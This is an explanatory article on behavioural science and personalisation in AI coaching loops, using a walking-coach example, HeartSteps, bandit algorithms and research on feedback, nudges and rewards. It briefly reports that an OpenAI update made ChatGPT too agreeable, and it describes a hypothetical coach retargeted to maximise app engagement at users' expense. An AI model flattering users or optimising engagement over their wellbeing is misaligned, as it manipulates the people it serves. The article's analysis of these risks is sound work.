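# Behavioural science and personalisation in AI feedback loops: benefit and manipulation

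## How an AI feedback loop works

An AI feedback loop is a cycle in which a system observes a person, responds, observes the reaction and adjusts its next response. For example, a music service records which songs a listener skips and changes the playlist, and a fitness app moves its reminders to the hours when its user tends to get up and walk. Many of the responses in such loops, including goals, reminders, praise and comparison with other people, come from behavioural science, the study of how people decide and act. Machine learning adjusts them according to how the person reacts. Together they let software find out, by trial and error on one person, what changes that person's behaviour.

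Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommender systems, the programs that pick what a website shows each visitor. They see the difference as one of degree, because recommender systems are more pervasive, persuasive and complex, work faster, and leave a trace. The trace matters most for a feedback loop. Television advertisers never learned how each viewer responded, but a platform can store what it suggested and what each person did next.

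### A walking coach, step by step

An app can coach an office worker who wants to walk more by reading the step count on her phone, sending her short messages and learning which ones get her walking. Researchers have built several such apps, including HeartSteps, which is for people with stage 1 hypertension (mildly high blood pressure). *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) explains how the app's learning algorithm works.

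The cycle starts with observation. By half past twelve the office worker has taken 1,900 steps, most of them before nine. HeartSteps would also look up her location, her steps in the last thirty minutes, yesterday's total, the temperature outside and how active she has been around this hour over the past week.

The software uses these readings to infer her state, including things that no sensor measures, such as whether she is free to walk and whether she is tired of messages. HeartSteps sends nothing if the sensors suggest that she is driving. To estimate whether she is tired of messages, Liao and colleagues use a running score that they call dosage. At each decision time, the software multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent her a suggestion since the last decision. A single suggestion's contribution to the score therefore halves after about fourteen decisions, or a little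 under three days. The score is a guess at her irritation based only on what the app has sent, so a user who enjoys the messages can have the same dosage as one who is about to delete the app.

Then the software chooses a response. Five times a day, HeartSteps chooses whether to send a suggestion. Other coaches have more options, such as the four kinds of message in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025): a prompt to review one's own recent activity, a reminder of the benefits of exercise, a warning about the costs of inactivity, and a comparison with other people. Both systems use algorithms related to the contextual bandit, which mostly picks what has worked in similar situations but occasionally tries something else in order to learn.

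The next step is to deliver the message, which means getting both the wording and the timing right. In some versions of the trial by Song and colleagues, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote a new message each day, drawing on a few lines the participant had written about how things were going. *SmartWalkCoach* (Zhang, Purwanto and colleagues, 2026) tested a coach that tracks a walker's location, pace and distance and talks to her along the way. Interviews with the twelve people who tried it suggested that encouragement helps at a milestone or when the walker is flagging, but gets in the way when she needs her attention for something else.

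The software then records the reaction as a single number, called the reward. In HeartSteps, the reward is the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the thirty minutes after the decision. On this scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a short walk by someone who hardly moves still raises the reward noticeably.

The last step is a nightly update, in which HeartSteps revises its estimate of how much a suggestion increases walking in each kind of situation. Suppose the office worker has walked after most lunchtime messages and ignored the evening ones. The next day, HeartSteps is more likely to send her a suggestion at lunchtime and less likely to send one in the evening. At five decisions a day, a ninety-day trial gives the software about 450 chances to learn about her. That is few for machine learning, and the data are noisy, so Liao and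 colleagues started each new user with estimates drawn from an earlier group.

### Two loops at once

The same messages are part of two cycles. In the first, the person adjusts her behaviour in response to the feedback. The office worker sees at lunch that she has taken 1,900 steps, walks the long way to the sandwich shop and watches the number rise. Even a plain pedometer that doesn't learn from its user can start this cycle. Psychologists call its active components, such as goal setting and self-monitoring, behaviour change techniques.

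In the second, the system adjusts its feedback to the person. This is one source of personalisation, which means changing the content, timing or form of a response according to data about one person. Personalisation does not require a loop. An app that asks for a user's age at sign-up and bases her target on it has personalised the target, even if it uses no later data about her.

The trial by Song and colleagues makes it possible to separate the effect of message choice from the effect of wording. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each of their 54 active participants to one of five methods of choosing and writing a message, which the participant then rated from 1 to 5. Fixed templates that the software picked at random averaged 2.62, and templates that the learning algorithm picked averaged 2.76, hardly any higher. The three methods in which a language model wrote the message averaged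 between 3.79 and 3.89. In this trial, nearly all of the gain came from wording that fitted the participant's day, and very little came from learning which type of message to send. Some of the gain may have come from length, since the templates were much shorter than the model's messages.

Each of the two loops disturbs the other. In the first HeartSteps study, 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. The software did not learn, and sent a suggestion with a constant probability of 0.3 at each decision time. Even so, the effect of a suggestion on walking shrank during the study. The people had changed although the treatment had not, so a system that settled on what worked for them in the first week would have been out of date by the fifth.

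The system's choices also affect what it can observe. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which a program sent officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discovered crimes there, their reports went back into the program, and it sent still more officers to the same places, until its estimate of where crime occurred no longer resembled the historical record. A walking coach can have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If it stops sending evening messages after two weeks of poor results, it will not detect that the office worker has since acquired a dog and may now respond to them. HeartSteps keeps the probability of sending a message from getting close to zero or one. Liao and colleagues did this so that statisticians could analyse the data afterwards, but it also gives the software some chance of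 detecting such a change.

Large platforms learn from millions of people together and apply the result to each. *Social Physics* (2026) describes the loop in recommender systems: past engagement trains the system, the system changes what people see, people behave differently, and their new behaviour becomes training data. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated such a loop using data from online shopping and music streaming. As people followed more recommendations, each person's consumption could become more varied, even though overall demand often became more concentrated on items that were already popular.

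These are simulations because the data needed to study a real loop are hard to get. A researcher needs to know what the system recommended, how the person reacted and when the company retrained the system on that reaction. Pedreschi and colleagues report that the available data typically cover only people's choices, and that the platforms own most of the data. *Social Physics* adds that these interventions often have no untreated control group. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell how much of people's behaviour on a platform was caused by the platform itself.

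### What the coach is built to increase

Every system of this kind has an objective, the quantity that its developers build or train it to increase. The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. The office worker wants to be healthier, but her coach cannot measure that every half hour, so it counts steps. The step count is an imperfect measure of her health. Liao and colleagues warn that a wristband also registers incidental hand movements, and a thirty-minute window cannot show whether a lunchtime walk replaced one she would have taken at six.

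Song and colleagues used a reward that was further removed from their goal. They meant their messages to help people reach a daily step count, but the reward was the participant's rating of the message. People rated reminders of the benefits of exercise at 3.74 on average and warnings about inactivity at 2.93. An algorithm that learns from those ratings will send fewer warnings, whether or not warnings get people to walk more. It is hard to say whether the better-liked messages also raised motivation, because only 28 participants completed matching surveys before and after, and the changes were small and mixed. The researchers recommended that future studies consider tracking steps or motivation daily.

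A proxy can also miss a benefit. Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026) describes a four-week study of 54 people using Bloom, the institute's coaching app. Participants whose app included a conversational coach increased their activity about as much as those whose app did not, but they were more satisfied with their activity and more likely to believe it was good for them. A system that optimised only for steps would have recorded little difference between the groups.

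Many companies design their products to increase engagement, meaning use of the product as measured by opens, clicks, session length and return visits. Suppose the company behind the walking coach needs advertising revenue and changes the objective from steps walked to minutes in the app. In the algorithm that Song and colleagues print, the objective enters only where the software observes the reward, so a programmer can put minutes there and leave every other line alone. The coach still uses data from the same phone, chooses from the same messages and learns in the same way.

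The product soon changes for the office worker. The old coach had learned that a short message at lunch gets her to go outside with the phone in her pocket. That produces only ten seconds of use, so the message counts as a failure under the new objective and the software stops sending it. The software detects that she opens the app when a colleague overtakes her on the leaderboard, lingers over the charts on the sofa at night, and returns promptly when a streak of active days is about to lapse. It then sends more of whatever prompts these behaviours. Whether she walks more or less doesn't affect what the software does next, so she could end up walking less without anyone at the company having intended it.

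Real objectives usually combine several measures, and companies seldom describe them in detail. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is a partial exception. The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to what is useful. That inference is fair, but return visits are also a form of engagement, and counting them doesn't distinguish the office worker who comes back because her walks are going well from the one who comes back because she is anxious about her streak. OpenAI also admits that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and promises better measures of long-term usefulness.

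The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), from a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, recommends much the same approach, which is to train models for users' long-term well-being instead of for answers that please them in the moment. This is good advice but hard to follow, because effects on well-being appear late and can't be measured directly, so developers have to find another proxy.

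The two walking coaches use the same sensors and algorithm, and would send many of the same messages, so inspecting the technique will not show which one is good for the office worker. The field has to work out when a system that learns how to change a person serves that person.

### Where these loops run now

Coaching of this kind has reached the mass market. In 2026, Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes an AI Health Coach. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, Bhatia (2026) found the app much improved but complained that its AI retains too much information and gives users too little control over their data. Recommendation feeds on social media, shopping and music services are older and reach into more of daily life.

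General chatbots may now be the largest setting for personal advice from a machine. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) cites OpenAI data showing that practical advice has become the largest category of requests to ChatGPT, at 28.1 percent. ChatGPT also has its own system loop. OpenAI describes a background process, called dreaming, that goes through a user's past conversations and revises what the model remembers about her. The Decoder reports that this memory is now a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and that it updates without any request from the user. ChatGPT's score on a measure of how well it takes personal preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent.

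Personal agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, observe more and can do more. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can both access emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). In December 2026, OpenAI made Dots available on a cheaper subscription tier, which *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents as part of the competition between the two companies. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a Dot that watches an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. The article adds that subscribers in the United States can approve purchases that a Dot proposes. A walking coach with those permissions could find the free half hour in the office worker's calendar and order the shoes once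 she had agreed.

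## When feedback changes behaviour and when it backfires

The walking coach depends on the assumption that people do better when they find out how they are doing. Psychologists have tested this for decades and found that feedback improves performance modestly on average. But the results vary widely, and in a large minority of experiments people who received feedback did worse than people who received none.

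### Closing the gap

Control theory gives the simplest account of why feedback should work. In this theory, people regulate themselves much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, by comparing their current state with a goal and acting on the difference. If the office worker has a target of 8,000 steps a day and has taken 1,900 by lunch, she can see from her step count that she is 6,100 short. Without the count, she might have thought she was having an active day.

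Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* that most theories of health behaviour concentrate on intentions and leave out what happens between setting a goal and reaching it. They cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 47 experiments, in which medium-to-large changes in people's intentions led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. Self-monitoring, or keeping track of one's own behaviour and its results, should help people act on their intentions, but few people do it unprompted. Most don't routinely check their energy use, bank balance or what they have eaten, and the researchers suspect that some of this is deliberate avoidance, which they call the ostrich problem.

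Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory holds that specific, demanding goals produce more effort than vague ones, and that effort depends on how far a person still has to go. The control theorists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier think the rate of progress matters too, because someone far from a goal but approaching it quickly is likely to feel encouraged. A coach could therefore report either that the office worker has 6,100 steps to go or that she is 900 ahead of this time yesterday. In the experiments that Harkin and colleagues pooled, monitoring the distance to the goal worked about as well as monitoring the rate of progress.

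Control theory also implies that feedback can reduce effort. A walker who has passed her target has a reason to stop, and one who is too far behind to catch up can get rid of the gap between her steps and her target by lowering the target or deleting the app.

Harkin and colleagues pooled 138 experiments, with 19,951 participants, in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged monitoring. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The programmes had a much larger effect on how often people monitored themselves (1.98) than on whether they reached their goals (0.40). If office workers' daily step counts have a standard deviation of 3,000, an effect of 0.40 is 1,200 extra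 steps, or ten to twelve minutes of walking. The average effect was 0.59 for physical activity and 0.23 for diet.

The true figure is probably below 0.40. Small studies in the set tended to report larger effects than big ones, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. A statistical correction for the presumed missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues consider this too severe, because the method can overcorrect when studies differ as much as these did, and the larger studies alone averaged 0.33. But they also report that better-designed studies generally found smaller effects.

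Monitoring progress had a larger average effect on goal attainment when people did it in public (0.55) than in private (0.19). Public monitoring may strengthen commitment, but it may also make participants keener to please the experimenter. Tracking a behaviour changed that behaviour (0.79) but had no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14), while tracking an outcome improved that outcome (0.62) without reliably changing the behaviour (0.17). These comparisons rest on between 4 and 30 studies each, but they suggest that a coach that counts steps will get the office worker to take more steps and won't necessarily improve the rest of her health.

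Monitoring can even make things worse. Harkin and colleagues mention an experiment by Carli and colleagues in which participants who tracked their exposure to ultraviolet light with a meter spent more time in the sun, took fewer precautions and burned more than people without one. Perhaps they took a reading below the danger level to mean they could stay out.

### The techniques in a walking coach

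Programmes seldom use monitoring alone, so it is hard to tell which part of a programme caused its effect. Harkin and colleagues describe a sixteen-week exercise and diet programme in which the activity diary was one of fifteen techniques. Inconsistent names make this harder. "Behavioural counselling" can mean teaching patients about their condition in one report and giving them feedback and rewards in another.

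In *The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy (v1) of 93 Hierarchically Clustered Techniques*, Michie, Richardson and colleagues (2013) set out to give the field a common vocabulary. They define a behaviour change technique as an observable, replicable and irreducible component of an intervention that could change behaviour on its own. They started with 124 techniques from six earlier lists and had 14 experts judge which were distinct and clearly defined. Another 18 experts sorted the techniques into groups, and the final list had 93 techniques in 16 groups. Six researchers then used it to label 85 descriptions of real programmes. They agreed well on whether a technique was present for 23 of the 26 techniques that came up at least five times.

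A walking coach uses at least six of the 93:

| What the coach does | Technique |
|---|---|
| Sets a target of 8,000 steps a day | Goal setting |
| Gives her a running count to check | Self-monitoring |
| Points out at lunch that she is 6,100 steps short | Discrepancy between current behaviour and goal |
| Sends a suggestion to walk at half past twelve | Prompts and cues |
| Describes what exercise does for blood pressure | Information about health consequences |
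| Shows how much her colleagues walk | Social comparison |

A technique's place on the list is not evidence that it works, because the experts were told that a technique might or might not have research behind it. The evidence for combining techniques is more encouraging. In the experiments that Harkin and colleagues pooled, monitoring had larger effects when programmes also included goal setting, action planning or feedback, and immediate feedback on behaviour helped most.

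*The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology* (Marques, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5,000 published studies have used the taxonomy, and replaces it with a larger, machine-readable version containing 281 techniques in 20 groups. Software can now draw on many more techniques, though there is still no guarantee that each one does any good.

### Feedback that lowers performance

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is the classic meta-analysis on harmful feedback. It covers 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Management. Feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size of 0.41, but performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons. Some of those falls must have been chance, since a small experiment can show a negative result even when feedback helped slightly.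 Kluger and DeNisi nevertheless concluded that the differences between results were too large to ignore, and they called feedback a double-edged sword in a later summary, *Feedback Interventions*.

In their explanation, feedback intervention theory, feedback can direct a person's attention to the details of a task, to the effort she is putting into it, or to her sense of who she is. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback became less effective as attention moved from the task towards the self. Suppose the coach points out that the office worker slows down after ten minutes and suggests a shorter loop. She can use that on her next walk. If it tells her instead that she is letting herself down, she may spend her lunch hour feeling bad, or protect her self-esteem by deciding that the app is useless.

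Less obviously, the theory implies that praise can distract too. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) tabulates some of the averages from the 1996 analysis. Feedback with praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it. Feedback that showed how a person had changed since the previous attempt had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.28 for feedback that did not. These figures compare different studies, so praise may have been more common in studies whose feedback was weak for other reasons. Kluger and DeNisi also write that the nature of the task changes the results in ways they don't understand well. Even so, this evidence gives developers little support for assuming that a cheerful message can do no harm.

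A newer synthesis from education, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), pooled 435 studies of students and found an average effect of 0.48, again with large differences between studies. Feedback worked better when it contained more information. It also had larger effects on knowledge and physical skills than on motivation and behaviour, which is discouraging for a walking coach, because the office worker already knows how to walk and needs the motivation to do it.

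### Comparison with the neighbours

Many apps and utility companies give people feedback by comparing their behaviour with other people's. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) left messages at people's homes that compared the household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less increased their consumption. Control theory would predict this if people treat the average as a goal, because a frugal household then learns that it can use more and still meet the goal.

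For some of the households, the researchers added a hand-drawn face, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more. The face added a sign of social approval or disapproval to numbers that only described what people do. With the smile, the frugal households no longer increased their use significantly. The researchers credit the message of social approval with eliminating the harmful effect in a retrospective article, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms: Reprise*.

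The company Opower applied the idea on a much larger scale with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours and give tips for saving energy. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed randomised experiments with 600,000 households and found that the average programme cut electricity use by 2.0 percent. For a household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, this is about what an old 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours. A utility would have to raise its prices by 11 to 20 percent to get the same reduction in the short run.

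The heaviest users account for much of the saving. The tenth of households that had used the most cut their consumption by 6.3 percent, while the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3 percent, so the letters did not cause frugal households as a group to use more. The letters also rated each household, using smiling faces to show approval, and Allcott tested whether these ratings affected consumption. He compared households that had just earned a better rating with those that had just missed it, and found no significant difference in their later consumption. The approval may still matter in ways that this comparison cannot detect, because the households that just missed a better rating also received the letter's other cues. On this evidence, though, smiling faces cannot be relied on to keep frugal households from using more.

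The effect also fades between reports. Allcott's earlier working paper, also called *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, covers a pilot with 80,000 households in Minnesota. Households that received a report every quarter saved less and less until the next one arrived, and then saved more again. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found the same pattern in a programme that had reached more than five million households. People reduced their use within days of each of the first few reports and soon slipped back. After repeated reports they slipped back less, and when the utility stopped sending reports to a random group after two years, much of the saving persisted, probably because those households had acquired new habits or more efficient appliances. A trial that ends after a month can therefore overestimate or underestimate the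 lasting effect, because it measures the initial effort and misses the habits.

The walking coach's feedback could backfire if it compares the office worker with colleagues who walk less than she does. If she averages 8,000 steps a day and reads that her colleagues average 6,000, she might reasonably decide to walk less and take the bus instead.

### How large are the effects of nudges?

A nudge alters behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without removing options or greatly changing their cost. Home energy reports and lunchtime reminders to walk are both nudges. (A later section discusses whether nudges manipulate people.) In 2022, three groups of researchers published very different estimates of how well nudges work.

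Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as making one option the default, worked better than reminders or information. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues applied a different correction to the same data and found an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

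The gap is so large because of how results are selected for publication. Suppose that a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 and that many teams test it, each with 50 people in each group. In a trial of that size, the result is statistically significant by the usual threshold only if the measured effect is about 0.4 or more. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will find a series of studies that agree on an effect at least four times the true one.

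In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos used the full records of two American nudge units, so they could count the failures as well as the successes. These units, one of which was the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, run trials for government agencies. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the sender wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the difference, and that the kinds of nudge tested explain most of the rest.

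The nudge-unit figure is the most trustworthy of these, and it counts against both sides of the dispute because nudges do have an effect, but a much weaker one than the academic literature suggested. Maier and colleagues also found that the effects varied so much that some nudges might work even if the average one does not. They found the evidence on defaults and other structural changes inconclusive.

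An effect of 1.4 percentage points is worthwhile for a government that sends a million letters, because 14,000 more people respond, but it is very hard to detect in one person's data. Suppose the office worker goes for a walk at about one decision time in six, and over ninety days the coach sends 225 suggestions and withholds 225. Chance alone will often produce a difference of three or four points between the times she gets a suggestion and the times she doesn't. Unless suggestions affect her far more than nudges affect most people, it will be hard to tell from her data whether they work.

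### Pressure and rewards

Feedback can also fail because people resent it. Psychological reactance is the urge to resist when we feel someone is threatening our freedom to choose. It can make the forbidden option more attractive, so someone told not to have a burger may want it more.

Rewards can also backfire. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory distinguishes doing something because it is enjoyable or personally meaningful from doing it for a prize or to avoid blame. When a reward becomes the main reason for doing something, the original motivation may weaken, and the behaviour may stop when the reward does. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments and found that people rewarded for taking part in an activity were less likely to continue it in their free time (an effect of –0.40), while positive feedback made them more likely to continue (0.33). The negative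 effect of rewards occurred with activities that people already found interesting. A badge for walking may therefore reduce the motivation of someone who loves walking, but not of someone who finds it a chore.

The finding about positive feedback need not contradict what Kluger and DeNisi found about praise, because the two analyses measured different things. Praise can make people more willing to continue with an activity without improving their performance, and for a walking coach, willingness matters more.

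In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts (2025) applies self-determination theory to apps. She argues that badges, streaks, leaderboards and messages that blame users for being lazy produce compliance that lasts only as long as people use the app, and many give up within weeks. Even designers who cite the theory often misapply it. Of 15 papers that she and her colleagues reviewed, 11 tried to make people enjoy the app rather than help them find their own reasons for the behaviour. She proposes that apps teach lasting skills and then gradually withdraw, and she treats falling use as a possible sign of success. She offers no trial evidence in this position paper, and the results on energy reports suggest that outside prompts can sometimes create habits that last after the prompts stop. A researcher could test her proposal by switching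 the coach off after three months and counting the office worker's steps in the fourth.

Tone affects reactance more directly than design does. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) compared three styles a chatbot could use to correct someone. They asked 158 people to imagine they were about to act against their own resolutions, for instance by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about the plan. A language model replied in one of the styles. The direct version told the person what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third, which the researchers call verbal leakage, imitated a slip of the tongue. The chatbot began to blurt out its disapproval, said "um" and switched to a gentler suggestion.

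Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7, and the researchers sorted their written answers by whether they intended to change their plans.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Unmoved | 52% | 27% | 40% |

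The polite style did best on nearly every measure that matters for changing behaviour. Cox and colleagues had wrongly expected the slips to be the most persuasive, because surprise can make people stop and think. Some people who received the direct version described textbook reactance. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that the advice was right. However, people found the polite style bland, and one said they would probably just forget about it.

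The experiment probably makes directness look worse than it is. The direct messages were curt orders, while some of the polite ones gave a reason, so part of the difference may come from the reason. Even the polite version scored below the midpoint of the scale for persuasiveness. No real food was involved, and each participant saw only two messages, too few to show whether boredom would undo the advantage of politeness over several weeks. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Rea and colleagues in which people exercised harder with an impolite robot than with a polite one. Participants found the polite robot friendly but sometimes insincere.

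Another way to reduce reactance is to state the request plainly and then add that the person is free to refuse, which a walking coach could do in half a sentence. Cox and colleagues describe work by Carpenter and Pascual in which this wording got more people to comply than a direct or a polite request did.

The averages also hide how differently people reacted to the same style. The slips reminded one participant of a sarcastic friend trying to keep them on track. Another felt shamed and expected to be too upset to eat.

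## How systems adapt guidance to one person

People can react very differently to the same message, so developers personalise their messages. Their methods range from sorting users by age to having a language model write a message for one person on one day. The more elaborate methods need more data about each user.

The simplest method is to divide users into fixed segments. An employer's walking programme might have one set of messages for people under 50 and another for everyone else. The office worker gets whatever the designers thought suitable for her age group, and nothing she does changes it. A questionnaire allows the software to tailor its guidance more closely. If she answers at sign-up that she has a bad knee and prefers to walk alone, it can leave out hills and group challenges, although the answer about her knee will be out of date once it recovers.

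Software that adapts to current context might suggest a lunchtime walk only if a user has been sitting for an hour and it isn't raining. But the designers wrote that rule, and it stays the same however she reacts. A system that learns from each response changes the rule, so if she likes walking in the rain, it can start sending suggestions on wet days. A language model can also write a new message that mentions the presentation she is nervous about, which no library of prepared texts would include.

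An app's description seldom makes clear which of these methods "personalised" refers to. In the messaging trial with 54 active participants described earlier (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*), the algorithm chose messages using daily questionnaire answers, such as how confident people felt about exercising, and learned one set of rules from everyone's ratings. Two people who gave the same answers at the same point in the trial would therefore have had the same chance of getting each type of message, whatever had worked for them before. HeartSteps, by contrast, ran a separate copy of its algorithm for each user.

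### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a programme that decides repeatedly, from current data, whether to offer support and of which kind. Designers describe such a programme by six parts, which for the walking coach would be roughly these:

| Part | In the walking coach |
|---|---|
| Decision points: when the software decides | Five times a day, about two and a half hours apart |
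| Tailoring variables: the data it uses | Location, steps in the last half hour, temperature, recent messages |
| Options: what it can do | Send a suggestion to walk, or send nothing |
| Decision rule: how the data lead to an option | Send if she isn't driving and a suggestion is likely to increase her walking |
| Near-term outcome: what the support should change soon | Steps in the next thirty minutes |
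| Long-term outcome: what the programme is for | Regular walking and lower blood pressure some months later |

The software learns from the near-term outcome because it can measure that outcome after every decision. The design therefore assumes that good results over enough half-hour periods will make a person healthier.

Most programmes of this type are simpler than HeartSteps. Guan (2026) reviewed 61 of them for adolescents and young adults and found that they typically offered support when a symptom score crossed a threshold, and relied mainly on self-reports. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 programmes for adults, found that 55 percent used only self-reports for tailoring. These programmes can adapt only after users answer questions about how they are, and the questions can become as tiresome as the advice. The review also found that 44 percent of the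 studies did not specify how they processed their data, which makes the programmes hard for others to rebuild.

### Choosing between two messages

A decision rule can also improve with use. The usual tool for this is the contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to spend money to find out which pays best. The walking coach has the same problem, because whenever it sends the message that has done best so far, it gives up a chance to learn about the others.

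Thompson sampling, which HeartSteps uses in a modified form, makes this choice by a weighted lottery. An action's chance of selection equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. Suppose the coach has two messages and has sent message *i* to the office worker *n* times, with *w* walks afterwards. If the software began with a uniform prior, meaning that it treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its current uncertainty about the true rate θ has this form:

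$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(1 + w_i,\; 1 + n_i - w_i), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{w_i + 1}{n_i + 2}$$

At each decision, the software draws one random value of θ from each message's distribution and sends the message with the higher value. A message that has been sent only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the higher value even if its average is lower.

Suppose message A suggests taking the long way to the sandwich shop, and message B invites her to see which colleague has overtaken her. She has walked after 12 of the 40 times she received A and 2 of the 10 times she received B. The estimated rates are 13/42, or 0.31, for A and 3/12, or 0.25, for B. The software is more likely to send A next, but there is a 32 percent chance it will send B. This is reasonable because, after only ten tries, B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 52 percent.

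Suppose the company counts app openings instead of walks. She opened the app after 16 of the 40 A messages and 6 of the 10 B messages, so the estimates become 17/42 for A and 7/12 for B.

| What counts as success | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Chance that the next message is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes for a walk | 0.31 | 0.25 | 32% |
| She opens the app | 0.40 | 0.58 | 87% |

The software favours a different message depending on the measure, although the office worker behaved the same way in both cases. Better learning would not correct this, because more data would only strengthen the evidence that B is the better message for getting her to open the app.

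HeartSteps chooses between sending a suggestion and sending nothing, and it takes the situation into account. Liao and colleagues give the rule for the probability of sending:

$$\Pr(\text{send}) = \Pr\{\, f(s)^{\top}\beta > \eta(x) \,\}$$

Here *f(s)* is a list of numbers that describes the current situation, including her location, her recent use of the app and her dosage (the running score of recent messages). The weights β determine how much each of these changes the benefit of a suggestion. The weights are not known exactly, so the software represents them by a bell curve that it updates every night. The threshold η is the estimated amount by which sending another message would reduce later benefit when her dosage is *x*.

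For example, the software might estimate that a suggestion at lunchtime makes her take about 10 percent more steps, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If another message had no later downside, the probability of a net benefit would be 84 percent. If she had received many messages lately and the later downside was equivalent to losing 5 percent of her steps, the probability would fall to 69 percent.

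HeartSteps keeps the probability of sending a message between 0.2 and 0.8 (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Did we personalize?*), so it does not use the 84 percent unchanged. Even if the office worker never walks after an evening message, she will still get one on about one evening in five.

### Randomising one person hundreds of times

The office worker walked after 12 of the 40 times she received message A, but she might have taken some of those walks anyway. To find out how many, researchers need to choose at random when to send her a suggestion, then compare those moments with similar moments when she did not get one.

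A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision point. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) presents the design as a way to find out whether, and in what circumstances, the components of a just-in-time adaptive intervention work. The first HeartSteps study had 37 participants and produced up to 7,770 random decisions. An ordinary trial of that size would have compared two groups of about 18 people.

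A system can choose what kind of message to send as well as whether to send one. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) describes MARS, a ten-day trial for people trying to quit smoking. Up to six times a day, the software randomly chose between no prompt, a prompt recommending a low-effort way of coping and a prompt recommending a higher-effort one.

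With such data, researchers can estimate the average effect of a prompt on what people do next, and check whether the effect is larger in the morning or shrinks over the weeks. Statisticians call this a causal excursion effect. It is the effect of a single departure from routine, sending or withholding a prompt now, among people who have been getting prompts at the trial's usual rate. The estimate may not hold for a coach that sends three times as many messages, because its users would be more tired of them.

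The design also cannot show whether the app as a whole helps, because everyone in the trial has it. Testing that requires a control group without the app. If suggestions work better at the office than at home, the trial can show the difference but not its cause, because researchers did not assign locations at random.

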